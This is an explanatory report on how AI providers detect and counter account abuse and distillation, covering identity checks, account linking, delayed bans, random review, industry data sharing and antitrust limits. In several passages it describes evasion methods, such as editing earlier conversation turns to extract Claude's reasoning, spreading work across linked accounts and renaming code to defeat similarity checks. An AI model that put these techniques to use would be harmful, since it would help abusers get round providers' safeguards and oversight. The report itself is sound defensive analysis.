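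OpenAI took this approach with Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access to models with fewer cybersecurity refusals. Existing individual members had until October 1, 2026 to add stronger sign-in protection and a physical security key. OpenAI had apparently extended the deadline by a month, since Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave it as September 1. Members who missed the deadline, including honest researchers who were slow to buy a key, lost some capabilities but could still use ChatGPT with standard access.

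Anthropic exempted existing customers from one of its safeguards against distillation. Attackers often edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic began preventing these edits with the model Fable 5.1, but only for new API accounts, perhaps because existing customers have software that depends on editing conversations. The exemption makes older accounts more valuable to anyone who wants to distil Claude.

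Organizations can recheck users after a suspicious event instead of on a set date. Officials in one state told GAO that when their system flags a change of bank details, they ask the beneficiary whether they meant to make it. Similarly, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if their account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Checks like these affect fewer honest customers than a general deadline, but a group that avoids drawing attention to its old accounts may never trigger one.

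A provider can also run a new search over past activity. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so reviewers had to examine a lot of harmless work to find the few projects that worried them.

Errors in rechecks affect people who had already met the rules. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak's lower tier and removed access from the affected members. It apologized and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee approval.

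### Linking accounts without linking strangers

Account linking is the main countermeasure against groups that spread their work over many accounts and replace the ones they lose. Anthropic says it tries to trace reseller accounts to an organization so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time. In its February distillation cases, Anthropic compared network addresses and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as one operation.

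If incomplete links let some accounts survive a ban, as Alibaba's second set did, the group can compare them with the accounts it lost and work out which habits to avoid. Some groups also remove links in advance. The dating-app studio gave parts of its code different names in each of more than 20 apps to defeat the similarity checks that app stores use to connect related apps.

A university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one internet address, so banning an address can shut out many honest users. Suppose 2,000 customers use an AI service through the same address and five of them belong to a fraud group. Banning the address would remove 1,995 honest customers. If the provider also requires a second match, such as an unusual sign-up pattern that only one honest customer in 500 shares by chance, about four honest customers remain alongside the five fraud group members. That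 is few enough to investigate but too many to ban automatically. The second match helps much less if the honest customers resemble one another, as students with the same university software might.

State unemployment officials told GAO that a shared federal database helps them find claims with suspicious bank accounts, Social Security numbers or internet addresses, and that they then send those claims for manual review.

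An account can be correctly linked to abuse even though some of the people using it had no part in that abuse. Anthropic traced one account's logins to network equipment that a banned account farm had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Banning a reseller cuts off all its customers, including any who thought they were using a legitimate service.

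### Delaying bans

When a provider bans an account immediately, the group using it can tell which action the provider noticed. If the provider instead bans all the accounts it has detected in a weekly batch, the group can't easily tell which of the week's requests led to each ban. Like any delayed answer, this slows probing.

Grouping closures works less well against an adversary who tests carefully. An adversary who tries one method per account can see which accounts survive the weekly closure and learn which methods are safe. The provider then hides when it detected each account but not why. It can hide more by varying the interval or leaving some detected accounts open until a later round, though that allows more harm.

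The harm from delaying a ban depends on how quickly the abuse does damage. With weekly bans, a detected account stays open for three and a half days on average. The dating-app studio was sending about 170,000 messages a day through Claude, so that delay would have allowed roughly 590,000 more. A hacker who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours would have finished long before the weekly ban. Delay is easier to defend for slow, low-value abuse, where the provider can limit the damage in the meantime. It mostly harms the victims of the abuse and the owners of stolen keys, who did not agree to it.

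There is little public evidence on deliberately delaying bans. The study of Twitter's mass suspension did not compare it with banning the same accounts one by one. Watching an active operation can be informative. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. Anthropic does not say whether it postponed any bans to keep watching.

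Providers can also act promptly but withhold the reason. When someone fails Daybreak's identity verification, OpenAI's support staff can't describe the checks behind the result or override it. This gives a fraudster less information, but leaves an honest applicant guessing at what went wrong. OpenAI is more open about individual requests. Users may see a message that the system has blocked a request or sent it to a different model. This helps honest customers fix a problem, but it also tells attackers at once that they have triggered a safeguard.

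### Reviewing at random

Random review gives adversaries no fixed threshold to learn and stay below. Suppose a provider's staff read one conversation in 1,000, chosen at random regardless of its automated detection score. A group that holds 5,000 conversations a month then has a 99% chance of having at least one read. Splitting the conversations among 100 accounts doesn't change this, although the provider still has to link the accounts to act against the whole group. A legitimate user with 50 conversations a month has about a 5% chance of having at least one read.

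Someone who needs only one dangerous answer has a 99.9% chance of escaping random review. The small risk of a review also won't deter a group that would lose only a cheap account. Reviewers also have to recognize the abuse, and single exchanges from the dating apps looked like ordinary role-play. For operations of that kind, sampling whole accounts would work better than sampling individual conversations, though each review would take longer.

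Randomness is also useful inside an organization. Managers of public programs told GAO that they assign cases to reviewers at random to prevent fraud. If employees can't choose their cases, a group that has bribed one of them can't count on that person to review its application.

Random review mainly harms legitimate users by reducing their privacy, because nearly everyone whose conversations are read will have done nothing wrong. Having software summarize conversations before any person sees them would reduce this exposure, but the summaries might omit the detail that reveals misuse. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider does not retain their conversations, so reviewers cannot sample them later. OpenAI requires projects with such agreements to have an additional arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, before they can use its restricted GPT-6 Cyber model.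 Customers who do not use that model can keep their privacy terms.

### Identity checks for riskier capabilities

Identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. They also help when a request alone doesn't reveal whether the user's purpose is legitimate. Anthropic's biological classifier allowed much of the toxin research described in the company's September report, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such specialized work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

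Limiting the check to riskier capabilities also limits the number of honest people it affects. If a provider had 10 million honest customers and 10% of those checked failed at the first attempt, checking everyone would result in a million failures. Checking only the 1% who wanted a restricted capability would result in 10,000.

The two companies' current rules differ considerably:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI's Daybreak, individual members |
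|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Certain capabilities, routine integrity checks or signs of abuse | Access to models with fewer cybersecurity refusals |
| Proof of identity | Original government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie | Identity verification, including a government ID check |
| Account security | No security key mentioned in the identity rules | Stronger sign-in protection and a physical security key |
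| After a failure | Several attempts, then a request for help | Another attempt if the system offers one, with no override by support staff |

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company does not accept scans, digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents as proof of identity. Organizations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

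OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. Its Astra model keeps its standard safeguards for Blue members and refuses less often only for Red members. OpenAI does not expect Daybreak's identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards.

The biggest weakness of identity checks is account theft. A thief who takes over a verified researcher's account gets the researcher's access without showing any documents. OpenAI's security keys address this, because the secret stays on the physical device and a thief can't copy it like a password. But security keys don't protect software that connects through an API key, because nobody has to sign in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires the customer's network address to be on an approved list, so a thief would have to send requests through the customer's own network. Willing accomplices remain a problem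 for all of these checks, as states found when people let fraudsters use their identities for a share of the benefits.

Some honest users can't pass because they may have no current photo ID, live in a region where the program isn't available or, in Daybreak's case, be under 18. Others may not want to hand over the documents. According to TechRadar, some users feared after Anthropic's announcement that the company might store their data or use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it does not train its models on identity data. Stronger security also creates new ways for people to lose their accounts. An OpenAI user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get back in, because support staff can't bypass the protection.

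### What agencies gained by pooling data

A group that moves to another organization can often start again with a clean record. Sharing signals, such as suspicious addresses or payment details, lets the second organization use what the first one learned. The US pandemic oversight committee set up an analytics centre for this purpose. By January 2025, according to GAO, the centre had supported 48 inspectors general and law enforcement partners in more than 1,000 investigations involving over 23,000 subjects and more than $2.4 billion in estimated losses. The centre can find groups that claim from several programs at once, which would be hard to detect from any one program's records.

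The $2.4 billion is the estimated loss in the cases the centre supported. It does not measure money recovered or fraud prevented, and investigators might have solved some of those cases without the centre. It is less than 1% of GAO's figure of roughly $300 billion for losses in the largest pandemic programs. The number of subjects, about 23 per investigation, is more informative because it suggests that the centre often worked on connected groups.

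Getting the data was slow. Officials at one government-wide oversight agency needed almost 70 agreements to do their work. Some state officials said privacy laws prevented them from sharing information among their own state's programs. Even when an agency obtains records from another system, staff may have to clean them, and officials said the records could be out of date by the time the cleaning was done.

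### What AI companies share

AI companies have a smaller arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. All its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous new capabilities, according to the association's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, but does not give the number of attacks this stopped.

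Only members take part in the sharing, although the association plans to try sharing with other AI developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and smaller developers were not members in August 2026, so if an organized group moved to one of them, the association's members could not warn that developer through this channel.

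Companies also warn one another directly. Anthropic sent details of the dating-app operation to the other AI developers whose models the studio had used, and told Apple and Google how the apps avoided detection in their stores. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the association to detect distillation.

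But the association's director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security reports a think tank's suggestion that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a code computed from a text, which two companies can compare without showing each other the text. With an ordinary hash, though, changing one word produces a completely different code, so comparing hashed prompts would catch a group only if it repeated its prompts exactly.

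Privacy limits what companies can exchange. Anthropic promises not to share a customer's identity data with anyone except its fraud-prevention partners and, when the law requires it, the authorities. This promise protects honest customers, but it also prevents Anthropic from giving another AI provider the passport details of someone it has banned.

Sharing can also multiply mistakes. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If all five automatically copied one another's bans, about one honest customer in 200 would lose access to all of them. A provider can avoid most of this harm by treating another company's warning as a reason to investigate, but it will act more slowly.

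### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing signs of abuse is probably legal in many cases, but the boundary is unclear. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, says companies fear prosecution if they exchange large amounts of user data or information that affects prices. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise argues that legal uncertainty keeps companies from cooperating on aims that policymakers support.

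Federal authorities faced the same problem with cybersecurity a decade earlier. In 2014, they said antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress put specific protections into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. According to Just Security, that law does not cover the current AI risks. Federal authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, which removed some of the reassurance companies had.

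Even the legal protections for sharing information about ordinary cyber threats are temporary. The latest extension lasts until December 11, 2026, according to Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*. A security executive told Alger that some organizations had stopped sharing when the law briefly lapsed in 2025. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains that expiry would affect protections against antitrust claims, other liability and disclosure in court. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to renew the law, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*.

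Members of both parties proposed similar protections for AI in July 2026. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says companies could share information and help one another against risks such as distillation by foreign adversaries. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal, and a company that relied on the protection would have to prove it had acted in good faith. Just Security's article supports the bill, but its writers advised the sponsors through an organization that had drafted an earlier proposal.

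The bill's list of covered risks is narrower than the misuse providers report. It includes help with biological or cyber weapons and serious threats to infrastructure. A romance scam or a network of deceptive dating apps would not obviously qualify, so companies might remain unsure whether they could share signs of the abuse that most resembles ordinary fraud. The bill addresses only antitrust law, so companies would still have to respect their customers' privacy.

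The prospects of an AI antitrust exemption are tied to the more controversial question of whether companies should be allowed to agree to delay developing or releasing a model for safety reasons, because the exemption would also protect those agreements. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports on a Senate effort to pass an AI exemption with defence legislation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's hostile response to companies that wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who considered such slowdowns opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities.

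Guidance would be quicker to issue than a law and easier to change. But it would not stop private companies or states from suing, and Just Security says that asking the authorities about a particular plan often takes months. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate proposal from October, under which the federal government would produce guidance on distillation and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence. This narrow measure avoids the argument over slowdowns, but guidance on how to detect distillation would not by itself settle what competitors may tell one another.

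### Telling less abuse from better hiding

A defender who introduces any of these measures will want to know whether it worked, and the number of accounts caught is a poor guide. This invented example shows two situations in which detections fall by half:

| | Before | Less abuse | Better hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad accounts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share caught | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Accounts caught | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
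| Accounts missed | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The provider sees only the third row. To find out which situation it is in, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the detector.

Account prices are one source of evidence, because they tend to fall when sellers find a way around a defence, as they did in the study of Google accounts. But prices can also fall because buyers have given up, so the provider should buy some accounts and measure how long they last. If accounts become cheaper and also last longer, this suggests that sellers are hiding them better, since weaker demand alone would not make them harder to catch.

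A second measure is how long a banned group takes to return, since a group that needs three months to rebuild was set back more than one that returns in three days. This measure leaves out groups that return unrecognized.

Another company's observations can help correct for this. Suppose a provider recognizes six returning groups, and a partner working independently finds ten, including four of the provider's six. The provider has recognized 40% of the partner's groups, so its six are probably about 40% of all the groups, which would make the total about 15. If the groups that are easy for one company to recognize are also easy for the other, the true number is higher. The calculation requires both companies to share enough information to tell whether they have seen the same group, which raises the same legal problems.

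Random samples of unflagged traffic give the most direct estimate of what a detector misses, but they have to be large. If reviewers examine 10,000 unflagged accounts and find no abuse, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 abusive accounts among 10 million.

Sampling more heavily where abuse is likely makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose a provider has 50,000 new accounts that paid with disposable card numbers, examines 1,000 of them at random and finds 20 bad ones. It can estimate that about 1,000 of the 50,000 are bad, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 1,500. Repeating the sample every few months would show whether that number was falling. Anthropic's 30-day search can't provide such a rate, because Anthropic selected activity by its association with particular institutions.

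Reviewers can also miss well-hidden abuse, so they should examine sampled accounts more thoroughly than usual, including their payments and links to other accounts. Otherwise they will repeat the detector's mistakes. The provider should sample banned accounts and people who abandoned an identity check in the same way, because honest customers who give up may never appeal.
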